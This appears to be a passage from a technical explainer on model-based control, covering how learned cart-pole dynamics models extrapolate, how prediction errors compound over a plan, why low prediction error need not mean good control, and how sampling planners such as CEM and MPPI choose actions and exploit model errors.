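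A smooth model can fit its training data well and still predict poorly in a nearby region. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the equations of a cart-pendulum held by a spring, using states from a restricted range, and measured errors inside that range and in a wider one around it. The error rose from 0.012 inside to 0.18 outside for a tanh network, and from 0.019 to 0.36 for a kernel method with a squared-exponential kernel. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 0.96. The errors outside were this large even though Sahoo and colleagues had used 40 points from the outer region to help choose among their trained models. Their own network, which learns an explicit equation, had a median error of 0.06 there.

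### Periodic units

Gravity's pull on the pole repeats every full turn, so units that also repeat are a natural choice. Networks with sine units can continue a periodic pattern beyond the data, but they are hard to train. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this is because shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima. They propose the unit x + sin²(x), which rises steadily like a ReLU and also oscillates. In their test on a sine, networks with this unit continued the wave outside the data with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude, while tanh and ReLU networks did not continue it. They also prove that a wide enough network of these units can approximate any continuous periodic function over all real numbers.

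That describes what the network can represent, but the period still has to be learned from the data. A recording within 30 degrees of the bottom covers only one sixth of a turn. Over that range, a sine whose frequency is 10% too low, with its amplitude adjusted to keep the same slope at the bottom, differs from the true pull by less than 1%. At the top, where the true pull is zero, it gives −3.7 rad/s². That error is one ninth of the linear fit's, but it is as large as the acceleration of a pole that has tipped about 20 degrees from upright.

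### Deep networks that drift towards a constant

A well-known result seems to contradict the linear growth of ReLU networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred, rotated or noisy images. The further the inputs moved from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was usually about the best prediction a model could make without using its input. For squared error, the best such prediction is the mean of the training outputs.

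They traced the drift to the network's layers. Training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of directions that the training inputs excite. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that line up poorly with these directions and shrink from layer to layer, until the network's fixed bias terms account for most of the output. The tendency has exceptions. Images designed to fool the network produce larger signals. A model that predicts age from photographs gave higher ages as speckled noise increased, possibly because the noise resembles wrinkles.

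How a dynamics model extrapolates depends on its inputs and architecture. Rocha and colleagues argue that predictions drift toward a constant in networks with many inputs, normalization layers or bounded outputs, and grow without bound in plain regression networks with few inputs. A cart-pole model with five input numbers and no normalization belongs to the second group. A model that works from camera images is closer to the networks Kang and colleagues studied, and its predictions would drift toward the average change of state in the recording. For a randomly pushed pole this average is about zero, so the simulated pole would freeze, much as it does with a Gaussian process.

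### Sine and cosine of the angle as inputs

An engineer can change the model's inputs instead of its units, replacing the angle with sin θ and cos θ. A model that takes the raw angle has two different inputs for the same upright pole, φ = π and φ = −π, depending on which way the pole swung up. The linear fit above predicts −34 rad/s² for one and +34 rad/s² for the other. With sine and cosine, the two inputs are the same, and full turns no longer take the pole outside the data.

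Aguilar and colleagues trained two tanh networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce sin(x) over one full turn. The networks were identical except that one took the raw angle as input and the other took its sine and cosine. Both had an error of 0.3% within the training range. On the next turn, the error was 156% for the network with the raw angle and 0.3% for the one with sine and cosine inputs. The second network did not have to extrapolate, because every angle in the next turn has the same sine and cosine as an angle in the training range.

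Unlike that experiment, random pushes from a hanging start do not cover the whole circle. In the new coordinates, the bottom is (0, −1) and the top is (0, 1), and the recording still contains no data near the top.

The new inputs do get gravity right, provided the model is simple enough. A model that is linear in sin θ, cos θ and F, fitted near the bottom, comes out as roughly

θ″ ≈ 10.79 sin θ + F

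At the top, the model now correctly predicts zero acceleration from gravity and an unstable equilibrium. But it still has the wrong sign for the push, because the true equation near the top is θ″ ≈ 10.79 θ − F. Holding the pole at rest 5 degrees past upright takes a force of +0.94 newtons. A controller using this model applies −0.94 newtons instead, which doubles the pole's initial acceleration away from upright compared with applying no force.

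A network with these inputs can make the effect of the force vary with angle, but the recording hardly constrains how. Near the bottom, the true factor −cos θ is almost the same as 1 − ½ sin² θ. The two are 0.866 and 0.875 at 30 degrees from the bottom, but −1 and +1 at the top. The sine alone cannot distinguish the top from the bottom, and the cosine barely varies in the recording. Any error proportional to 1 + cos θ is 15 times larger at the top than at the 30-degree edge of the data.

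If the engineer also supplies the product F cos θ as an input to a linear model, the ambiguity nearly disappears, because the only remaining question is whether the effect comes from F or from −F cos θ. These differ by 13% at 30 degrees, so with random forces up to 10 newtons and the noise level assumed earlier, two dozen samples are enough to tell them apart. Choosing that product requires some knowledge of the mechanics.

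To extrapolate well, a model needs the right inputs and must also be a simple function of them. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on a product of two concentrations. Given the product as an input, linear regression had no error outside the training range, while a neural network was off by 17%. A network given the raw concentrations was off by 24%. They found the same pattern when they trained models on real planets close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of planets further out. A network on the raw values was off by 79%, a network on their logarithms by 61%, and linear regression on the logarithms by 3.8%. In a simulation of bodies attracting each other, Xu and colleagues found a milder benefit. Their networks extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances when given a precomputed gravitational term as an input.

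Inputs that are only partly right can increase a network's error outside its training range. In a synthetic benchmark with several angles, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sine and cosine inputs whose frequency was 10% off. Inside the training range, its error was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 of a network with the exact inputs. Outside, its error was 0.258, compared with 0.008 with the exact inputs and 0.554 with raw angles. When they converted only some of four interacting angles, the error outside was between 0.50 and 0.60, higher than the 0.35 with none converted. For a rigid pole, the period is known because one turn is always 2π.

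Covering the range of angles can also still take a lot of data. Even with exact inputs, the networks in that benchmark needed about 4 samples per angle in every combination, or 4ᵈ samples for d angles. That is few for a cart-pole but about 16,000 for a seven-joint arm, before counting velocities and torques. Sine and cosine inputs don't help with velocities and torques, so the model must still extrapolate the squared-speed term to the faster motion of a swing-up. Equation-learning and Lagrangian networks build more of the mechanics into the model.

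## How prediction errors grow over a plan and how replanning corrects them

A controller can balance a pole using a model that is 20% wrong about the effect of every push, because it measures the state again after each action and corrects the remaining error. The same model can be useless for predicting where the pole will be in two seconds. Both facts matter in model predictive control, which starts from a fresh measurement at each step but chooses its actions using long simulations.

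### Errors of size and errors of sign

The smallest example has one state variable x and one action u:

next x = a·x + b·u

Let a = 1.1 and b = 1, so that without control x grows by 10% at every step. The controller has only estimates of these numbers, â and b̂. It picks the action that would bring x to zero in one step if the estimates were right, which is u = −(â/b̂)·x. Putting that action into the true system gives

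next x = (a − b·â/b̂)·x

With â = 1.0 and b̂ = 0.8, both estimates are wrong, and the factor is 1.1 − 1.25 = −0.15. Each push overshoots zero and leaves x with the opposite sign and 15% of its previous size. After three steps, x is less than 0.5% of its original size.

This works because the controller replans. If it planned only once, it would push once and stop, because its model predicts that x is now zero. The leftover 15% would grow by 10% a step, and after 20 more steps x would be as far from zero as it started. Replanning also limits the error from effects that the model leaves out. If an unmodelled force adds 0.1 to x at every step, x settles at about 0.09 with replanning. Without it, x reaches 1.6 after ten steps and 116 after fifty.

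Now let b̂ = −0.8, which has the right size but the wrong sign. The factor becomes 1.1 + 1.25 = 2.35, so x more than doubles at every step. Measuring again doesn't help, because the controller pushes x in the wrong direction after each measurement.

With â = 1.0, the loop is stable for every b̂ between 0.48 and 10. The controller can therefore overestimate the effect of its action almost tenfold, or underestimate it by about half. Any negative b̂ makes the loop unstable, because the factor then exceeds 1.1.

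The linear model fitted to a hanging pole makes both kinds of error. It overstates the effect of a push by 19% at thirty degrees from the bottom, which feedback easily compensates for. Above the horizontal it gets the sign of the effect wrong, and replanning only repeats the mistake. Real machines tolerate less model error than this example because their motors have limited force and respond with a delay.

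### Certainty equivalence

In control theory, certainty equivalence means fitting a model and then designing the controller as if the model were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses how much performance this loses when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. For state x and control input u, the next state is A·x + B·u plus random noise. The goal is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set the penalties on deviations and effort. If A and B are known, the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K.

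Suppose the estimates of A and B are each within ε of their true values. Mania and colleagues prove that, if ε is small enough, the cost of the controller designed from these estimates exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant times ε².

The excess cost grows with the square of the estimation error because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, where the best controller lies. A small error in the controller therefore has almost no first-order effect. In the one-variable example, if the cost counts only x² and noise of constant strength disturbs every step, a closed-loop factor f multiplies the average cost by 1/(1 − f²). With f = −0.15, the cost is 2.3% above the optimum. Halving both estimation errors, to â = 1.05 and b̂ = 0.9, reduces the excess to 0.45%, about a fifth as much. The theorem also requires a penalty on control effort, but the square arises for the same reason.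 Estimation error usually shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, so the excess cost shrinks as 1/N.

An earlier controller by Dean and colleagues allows for the worst case within the estimated error, and its guaranteed excess cost shrinks only in proportion to ε. But that guarantee holds for much larger errors, whereas certainty equivalence needs a far smaller ε before it is sure to stabilise the system. So a controller that ignores model error does better when the model is good, and one that allows for it is safer when the model is only moderately good. Dean and colleagues had already observed both effects in experiments. The constant in front of ε² in the certainty-equivalence bound becomes very large if the system is hard to steer, or if even the best controller damps disturbances slowly.

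The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear systems, but it suggests why control works well near the data. The model's local A and B are close to the true ones there, and the loss in control performance is second-order in the remaining error. The linear pole model's sign error above the horizontal is far larger than the theorem allows.

### How errors compound

Feedback corrects the steps that the controller executes, but not the simulated ones. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which develops a learned model for flying quadrotors, describes how the model therefore starts each simulated step from a state that accumulated error has already shifted away from the true trajectory.

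A short derivation shows how fast the gap can widen. Write next(s, a) for the true next state and model(s, a) for the predicted one. Let sₖ be the true state after k steps, ŝₖ the simulated one, and eₖ the distance between them. Both start from the same measured state and receive the same actions. Two assumptions are needed:

- The model's one-step error is at most ε.
- The true dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that one step carries two states that are a distance d apart to states at most L·d apart.

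Then

eₖ₊₁ = ‖model(ŝₖ, aₖ) − next(sₖ, aₖ)‖
≤ ‖model(ŝₖ, aₖ) − next(ŝₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖next(ŝₖ, aₖ) − next(sₖ, aₖ)‖
≤ ε + L·eₖ

The first term is the new error of this step, and the second is the old error after the dynamics have stretched or shrunk it. Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying the rule k times gives

eₖ ≤ ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the bound in this form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the approximate version ε·Lᴴ/(L − 1) for a horizon of H steps and credits it to Asadi and colleagues (2018).

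If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the error stays bounded. If L equals 1, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If L is above 1, the error can grow exponentially.

The held-out error can underestimate ε in this bound. The first term compares the model with the truth at the simulated state ŝₖ, but held-out recordings contain only real states. Once a simulated rollout leaves the region that the data cover, ε can be many times larger than the held-out error. The derivation also works with the one-step error measured at the true states, but then L has to be the Lipschitz constant of the learned model, which the one-step loss does not limit outside the data.

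### The same model at the top and at the bottom

Near upright and without a push, the pole from the previous section, with M = 1 kg, m = 0.1 kg and l = 1 m, obeys θ″ ≈ 10.79 θ. The pole soon falls at a speed of 3.285 times its angle per second, since 3.285 is the square root of 10.79. Errors with this ratio of speed to angle form the growing mode, which increases by a factor of e^3.285, or about 27, in one second and doubles every 0.21 seconds. An error in the angle alone grows about 13-fold in a second, because half of it belongs to a mode that dies out.

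The growing mode multiplies an error by 1.068 in each 0.02-second step. If the model adds an error of 0.001 radian, about a twentieth of a degree, to this mode at every step and always in the same direction, the total after 50 steps is 378 times the one-step error, or 22 degrees. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 4 degrees. A systematic error is therefore much worse than noise of the same size, and a model that has learned the wrong shape makes systematic errors.

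The bound depends on the units. With angles in radians and speeds in radians per second, the Lipschitz constant of one step is 1.125, so over 50 steps the bound allows an initial error to grow 360-fold, while the true worst case is 48-fold. Measuring speed in multiples of 3.285 rad/s lowers the constant to 1.068 and the bound to 27-fold, which equals the true worst case in those units. The bound is useful for telling stable systems from unstable ones, but it often overstates the error.

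Near the bottom, the same errors are almost harmless. In a frictionless hanging pole, an error becomes an oscillation of constant size, so 50 errors of 0.001 radian add up to at most 0.05 radian, or about 3 degrees. Friction makes old errors fade. If an engineer tests a model's 50-step predictions on data from a randomly pushed hanging pole, the test covers the region where errors grow least. It will underestimate the prediction errors near the upright position even if the model's one-step error is equally small there, and the previous section gave reasons to expect that one-step error to be much larger.

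### Measured errors in learned models

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much the growth of prediction errors depends on the system itself. They built linear systems with three state variables and set all three eigenvalues to the same chosen value. Disturbances in such a system die out when that value is below 1. For each value, they trained networks on 100 trajectories, then used the networks to predict 100 others from their starting states and recorded actions.

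In clearly stable systems, the error leveled off after a few steps instead of compounding, and systems with poles up to about 0.25 hardly differed. As the poles approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot sensibly. More noise in the system raised the general level of error but did not make predictions diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 also had no notable effect on error growth, as long as the stretching by the dynamics stayed the same.

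Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levels off only when the predictions are already useless for control. Their experiments used a new matrix for the effect of the actions in every trajectory, so no model could learn that effect and the random actions acted as extra noise. Removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold. On these simple systems, a model that always predicted zero also did about as well as the networks.

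They also tested a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor, both balancing around an unstable point, and a simulated arm reaching for a target. The error curves were similar for the two balancing tasks but different for the arm. The ranking of model types changed from one robot to the next, so no single architecture or loss fixed the problem.

Adding more data of the same kind helped little. On the linear systems, accuracy stopped improving after about ten training trajectories. On the robots, the distribution of the data mattered more. Lambert and colleagues measured one-step errors along each trajectory, always starting from the true state. The errors fell as the controllers settled the robots near their targets, because most of the training data came from there. Accuracy was higher where the training data was denser, but those may not be the states a task requires.

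Replaying recorded actions is also an easy test of a model. When Lambert and colleagues instead had the controller compute its actions from the simulated states, the error was about ten times as high on every robot, because a wrong state led to a wrong action, which led to a worse state. A sampling planner that tries fixed action sequences avoids this loop, but its sequences don't come from the recording either. Lambert and colleagues knew of no way to check the model's accuracy on them in advance.

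### How far ahead to plan

Growing prediction errors limit the useful length of the planning horizon. Nagabandi and colleagues tested a model of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by having it predict a whole one-second trajectory from the first state and a recorded sequence of 100 actions. Some variables stayed close to the truth, while others, such as the body's forward position, drifted away. Control got worse when they lengthened the horizon, which they attribute to these inaccurate later predictions. Very short horizons also made control worse, possibly because the planner then chose actions with high immediate reward that led to states the robot could not recover from. For running, they settled on 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds.

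Swing-up needs a longer planning horizon because the pole has to swing back and forth, and half a swing of a one-metre pole takes about a second. Lutter and colleagues planned 1.25 seconds (125 steps) ahead for cart-pole swing-up and between 0.25 and 0.75 seconds for their other tasks. They tuned these horizons using the exact simulator as the model, so the horizons reflect what each task requires, not how far ahead a learned model can be trusted. For swing-up, a learned model has to make long predictions that end with the pole near upright, where errors grow fastest.

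A short horizon also leaves out later consequences. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a useful short rollout does not show that a safety condition will hold for longer. With a horizon of 0.2 seconds, for instance, a plan can look safe although the cart is already moving too fast to stop before the end of its track.

Frequent replanning is the main protection against bad predictions late in the plan. An upright pole's unstable mode grows by 7% between measurements at 50 updates a second, and doubles at five. Lutter and colleagues tested less frequent replanning. On the walker (a two-legged robot) and on a task of catching a ball in a cup, ensembles of deterministic networks kept their performance, while ensembles of stochastic networks, which predict a spread of next states, lost much of theirs. On the cart-pole the two types did about equally well. Less frequent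 replanning also leaves the planner with fewer candidate sequences to compare, so model error is only part of the reason for the losses.

### Training on several steps at once

If the planner needs many-step predictions, the obvious remedy is to train on them. A multi-step loss starts from a recorded state, feeds the model its own predictions for H steps under the recorded actions, and adds up the squared errors along the way:

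L(w) = (1/(H·N)) Σ Σₕ ‖sₜ₊ₕ − ŝₜ₊ₕ‖²

The inner sum runs over steps h = 1 to H and the outer sum over N starting points. Each variable is divided by its spread in the data. The loss is now larger for an error that grows along the trajectory than for one that fades. The model also trains on its own slightly wrong predicted states, so it learns to return from them to the recorded path.

Lutter and colleagues compared different values of H on data that included both random and skilled behaviour. Training on up to ten steps gave better control than one-step training, and three to five steps worked best, although the planner looked ahead much further. The gain was small on the cart-pole and the walker. On the ball-in-a-cup task and on a task of spinning an object with a robot finger, the multi-step loss was necessary for a high score. (Their separate search for the best settings chose 20 steps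 for the cart-pole, so the rule of three to five is not strict.)

At longer training horizons (H), prediction error over half a second kept falling, but control stopped improving and got worse on the finger and cup tasks. Starting with the one-step loss and gradually raising H gave results similar to or worse than using the final H throughout.

Later theory explains part of this. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compared three ways to predict H steps of a stable linear system:

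- fit a one-step model with the one-step loss and apply it repeatedly
- fit the same sort of model with the multi-step loss
- fit a separate predictor for each future step

If the model receives the full state and there is a lot of training data, the one-step loss gives the smallest error, followed by the multi-step loss and then the separate predictors. The one-step loss uses the fact that the same rule applies at every step, and its training targets aren't blurred by noise that builds up over several steps. The separate predictors also have many more parameters to estimate.

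The order reverses when the measurements leave out part of the state, such as when a sensor measures the pole's angle but not its speed. A one-step model is then wrong however much data it has, and applying it repeatedly can magnify the error. The separate predictors have the smallest lasting error, and the multi-step loss comes in between. Somalwar and colleagues find that these trade-offs persist in closed-loop control. When the full state was measured, the one-step loss often gave a lower control cost than the multi-step loss.

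This seems to contradict the gains that Lutter and colleagues found with the full state, but the theorem assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics. A neural network fitted to contact between a ball and a cup only approximates those dynamics, so it is closer to the second case, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

Other recent work avoids one-step models or combines losses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates an entire future sequence at once by turning noise into data in stages. It had lower compounding error than one-step models, which performed worse as simulations got longer. The comparison involved training a controller from a fixed dataset, not MPC.

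Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, studied a model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and plans in that compressed space. They replaced its short-horizon loss with a multi-step loss and added a signal that estimates whether the goal can be reached in the remaining steps. Together, the two changes raised success on the Wall task from 52.8% to 83.6%. The researchers argue that accurate prediction was not enough because distances in the compressed space did not reflect how hard it was to get from one state to another.

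Multi-step training does not extend the data's coverage. Every training trajectory still starts and ends at a recorded state, so a model trained on a hanging pole learns to predict motion near the bottom over more time steps, but learns nothing about how the pole moves near the top.

### Why low prediction error does not ensure good control

The one-variable system also shows that a model with lower prediction error can control worse. In this example, a is still 1.1 and b is still 1. The recorded values of x have a typical size of 1, and the recorded actions are independent of x and have a typical size of only 0.05. The model with â = 1.0 and b̂ = 0.8 has a typical one-step error of 0.100, nearly all of it from â. A second model has â = 1.1, which equals a, and b̂ = −0.8, so its error is 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.090. The second model has the lower held-out error, but using it for control multiplies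 x by almost 2.5 at every step, while using the first brings x to zero.

The training loss averages prediction error over the recorded data, where actions made little difference. Control depends on the effect of the actions, so a small part of the prediction error determines how well the controller performs. The guarantee for certainty equivalence is consistent with this, because its ε is the error in the matrices A and B rather than in the predictions. Low prediction error implies accurate A and B only if the recorded states and actions vary enough in every direction.

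Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 cart-pole models and compared each model's accuracy, measured by the likelihood it assigned to unseen data, with the reward it earned under MPC. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole state space. Reward and accuracy also peaked at very different times during training.

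They then looked for a model that had a high likelihood but controlled the system poorly. Starting from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, near the maximum of about 180, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The search aimed to lower the reward and penalised any loss of likelihood. The adjusted model earned a reward of 98, with a slightly better likelihood than the original. The two models produced similar plans along an expert trajectory except at one moment. Nobody would make this change in practice, but it shows that models with similar likelihoods can differ widely in control performance.

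As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples near the best trajectory, which improved control with small datasets. Data taken too close to that trajectory made control worse, however, because the controller strays from it into states the data don't cover. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand, which is usually what the engineer wants to find.

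Prediction accuracy still matters despite objective mismatch. Lutter and colleagues saw reward rise as error fell while a model trained, but the error could not be used to rank finished models. In the cup task, planning succeeded only with coarse time steps of about 0.04 seconds, even though prediction error was about ten times as high as with 0.02-second steps. They suggest that the exact path after a collision hardly matters there, provided the ball can't pass through the cup. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also calls the relationship between accuracy and reward nuanced. It cites work in which more accuracy brought diminishing returns, and a theoretical argument that one-step data contain all the information the model and the controller need.

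In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) trained models of a small excavator's arm on 68 minutes of remote operation by a human. They chose four models whose errors over 80 steps, or four seconds, differed by about 2%, and used reinforcement learning to train controllers by trial and error in each simulated model. Controllers trained in the model with the lowest error performed so poorly in simulation that the team left that model out of the real tests.

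The other three controllers each tried to reach 100 target positions on the real arm, to within 12 centimetres and 0.08 radian:

| Model | Error over 80 steps | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicting changes in position | 0.005586 | 43% |
| Network predicting changes in velocity | 0.005675 | 99% |
| Spline-like network (KAN) predicting changes in position | 0.005563 | 69% |

Leiva and colleagues expected the planner to try action sequences unlike any in the recording, so they did not rely on prediction error to choose a model. Instead, they built controllers from the models and compared how well they ran. The model with the highest error gave the best controller. An MPC controller that used the same model reached 98% of the targets in simulation and 71% on the machine. In some arm positions, it sent commands that were zero or that alternated too quickly to move the hydraulics.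 Leiva and colleagues suspect that the model's predictions were misleading in those regions.

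## How sampling-based planners choose actions and why they favour the model's mistakes

An error in the model does no harm unless the planner simulates an action sequence that the error affects. But a planner that simulates thousands of sequences is likely to find some that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

All the planners below search for a plan with a low predicted cost. A plan is a list of H actions, A = (a₁, …, a_H), where H is the planning horizon. Its predicted cost J(A) is the total cost of a rollout that starts at the measured state and applies those actions in the model. For example, a 50-step cart-pole plan with one force per step is a list of 50 numbers.

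### Random shooting

Random shooting draws K sequences at random, simulates each one, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest J. It repeats this with K new sequences at the next control step. The method needs no derivatives, and a computer can simulate all K sequences in parallel. Nagabandi and colleagues chose it for its simplicity, to show how much their learned models could do, and warned that it might not be enough for longer horizons or higher-dimensional actions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a sampling distribution that is too broad or badly centred wastes most of the simulations.

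The cart-pole is hard for random shooting because independent random pushes mostly cancel. With actions from −1 to 1, a steady half-strength push over 50 steps sums to 25. The largest sum among 1,000 independent random sequences is about 13 on average, and among 10,000 it is about 16, so ten times the computation adds very little.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses the results of one batch of samples to decide where to draw the next. It gives every action in the plan its own normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation, and then works in rounds:

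1. Draw K sequences from the current distributions and simulate them.
2. Keep the E sequences with the lowest predicted cost, called the elite.
3. Set each action's mean and standard deviation to those of the elite:
   μ = (1/E) Σ Aⱼ and σ² = (1/E) Σ (Aⱼ − μ)², where the sums run over the elite sequences.
4. Go back to step 1, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Execute the first action of the final mean.

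For example, suppose the cost function rewards only a large net push over the 50 steps, with K = 300 and E = 30. In the first round, the sums of the best 30 sequences average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the refit makes this the new mean. Each action contributes only a fiftieth of the sum, so the refit hardly narrows the spread of any single action, and the next round can shift the mean by about as much again. After about five rounds, or 1,500 simulations, the mean sequence is a half-strength push in one direction.

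*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), which introduced the widely used PETS method, also reported faster learning with CEM than with plain random shooting.

Controllers usually adapt CEM to repeated planning. Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, describe two standard changes. Each control step starts from the previous step's mean, shifted by one action. Each refit also keeps part of the old mean, because a small elite set gives a noisy estimate of the mean's many values.

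Pinneri and colleagues also point out that the final mean is an action sequence the planner has never simulated. For example, a controller can swing up a hanging pole by pushing left first or right first. If the elite contains both kinds of sequence, their mean may be close to no push. They therefore execute the first action of the best sequence found.

### Model predictive path integral control

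Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples around a current plan, but it uses every sample instead of an elite. It adds random noise to the current plan to produce K sequences, simulates them, and replaces the plan with their weighted average:

new plan = Σ wₖ Aₖ, with wₖ = exp(−J(Aₖ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−J(Aⱼ)/λ)

The controller executes the first action and uses the rest as the starting plan for the next step. Many implementations, including the one in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026), subtract the lowest cost from every J before computing the weights. This leaves the weights unchanged but keeps the exponentials from all becoming too small for the computer to represent.

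The temperature λ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost sequences. For three sequences with costs 10, 11 and 15, λ = 1 gives weights of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. With λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost sequence gets almost all the weight, as in random shooting. With λ = 100, the weights are almost equal. The planner converges on the exact optimum only if λ falls towards zero over the iterations, as *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) notes. With a learned model, that would be the optimum of the model's predictions, including their errors.

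According to *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026), each MPPI update estimates a descent step from samples around a single centre, so the search stays local. What the planner can find then depends on the size of the noise. In *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), MPPI with a one-second horizon swung up a cart-pole faster as the noise increased, but never swung it up when the only noise was the system's own small disturbance. In *Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Williams, Wagener and colleagues later used MPPI with neural-network models on a simulated cart-pole swing-up and quadrotor, and on a real vehicle driving aggressively.

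### Gradient-based planning

A neural network is differentiable, so a planner can also calculate how J changes with each action and move all the actions downhill together:

A ← A − η ∇J(A)

Here η is the step size. Each iteration simulates one rollout and then applies the chain rule backwards through all H steps of the model. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) argues that sampling is inefficient because it ignores these gradients.

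In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) took 100 gradient steps for each plan. Their CEM baseline simulated 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts. A gradient step takes more computation than a plain rollout, but the gradient-based planner still uses much less in total.

### Typical numbers of samples and horizons

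Published settings vary widely:

| Study and task | Planner | Sequences per round | Rounds | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagabandi and colleagues, half-cheetah running | Random shooting | 1,000 | 1 | 20 steps (0.2 s) |
| Nagabandi and colleagues, one-legged hopper | Random shooting | 1,000 | 1 | 40 steps (0.8 s) |
| Nagabandi and colleagues, four-legged ant | Random shooting | 15,000 | 1 | 5 steps (0.1 s) |
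| Lutter and colleagues, cart-pole swing-up | CEM | 200 | 1 | 125 steps (1.25 s) |
| Pinneri and colleagues, cart-pole swing-up from images | CEM | 1,000 | 10 | 12 model steps |
| Agrawal and colleagues, navigation and manipulation | CEM | 300 | 30 | 5 model steps |

The ant has eight actions per step, which helps explain its large K and short horizon. Lutter and colleagues had the longest horizon but needed only 200 sequences and one round per control step. Their planner replanned 100 times a second, and a planner that starts each step from the previous plan continues its refinement from one control step to the next. They also didn't sample actions independently.

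### Sampling sustained pushes

One way to sample sustained pushes is to make neighbouring actions similar. Pinneri and colleagues replaced CEM's independent noise with coloured noise, which varies more slowly as its exponent β increases. Their planner also carries some elite sequences over to the next round and the next control step, and shrinks K as the search narrows.

The tests used exact simulators as models, so the results measure only the search. With 100 simulated sequences per control step, the planner completed a pick-and-place task 81% of the time, against 29% for standard CEM. On a door-opening task that gives no reward until the door moves, it succeeded 96% of the time, against 0% for standard CEM. Coloured noise made the largest difference of all the changes.

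The best β depends on the task. Pinneri and colleagues used 0.25 for the half-cheetah, which needs fast alternating movements, and 3.5 for a simulated hand carrying a ball to a target. For cart-pole swing-up with a model learned from images, their planner scored 773 with 366 sequences per step. Standard CEM scored 702 with 366 sequences and 768 with 10,000. They trained only three models per setting and the spreads of the scores overlap, so this shows at most a modest gain. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) includes a version of the method with β = 2.

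Another way is to sample only a few control points and interpolate linearly between them. Lutter and colleagues used 63 control points for the 125 steps of their cart-pole plans and 10 for the 50 steps of their walker plans, and combined them with coloured noise. If a planner covers the 50-step cart-pole plan with six independent control points, one every ten steps, about 20 of every 1,000 sequences have a net push at least as large as that of a steady half-strength push.

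Both methods restrict the planner to smooth plans. This is a disadvantage if the task needs quick reversals, but it also removes many of the jerky sequences that the training data may not contain.

### Choosing the best of many wrong predictions

A better search also finds the model's errors more easily. Suppose K plans are all equally good, and the model's predicted value for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is simply the plan with the largest error in its favour. On average, the chosen plan is overrated by about

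- 1.5s among 10 plans
- 2.5s among 100 plans
- 3.2s among 1,000 plans

Each of these factors is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same calculation for auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value, and for choosing the best-scoring of several candidates. The effect is called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and in model-based control it is usually called model exploitation.

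Real plans also differ in quality. If their true values vary with standard deviation t, independently of the errors, and m is the factor from the list above, the chosen plan is overrated by

m · s² / √(s² + t²)

and its true value exceeds the average by

m · t² / √(s² + t²)

With *t* = 2*s* and *m* = 1,000 plans, the planner overrates its chosen plan by about 1.4*s*, but that plan is truly better than average by about 5.8*s*. Both quantities grow with *m*. Under these assumptions, searching more plans finds a better one on average even though its predicted value is more inflated, so overrating does not by itself make control worse.

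For choosing a plan, ranking the plans correctly matters more than predicting their exact scores. A model that overrates every plan by the same amount forecasts poorly but still leads to the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines a model as safe for planning if it does not reverse the true ordering of policies, the rules by which a controller picks its actions.

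### Correlated errors and errors away from the data

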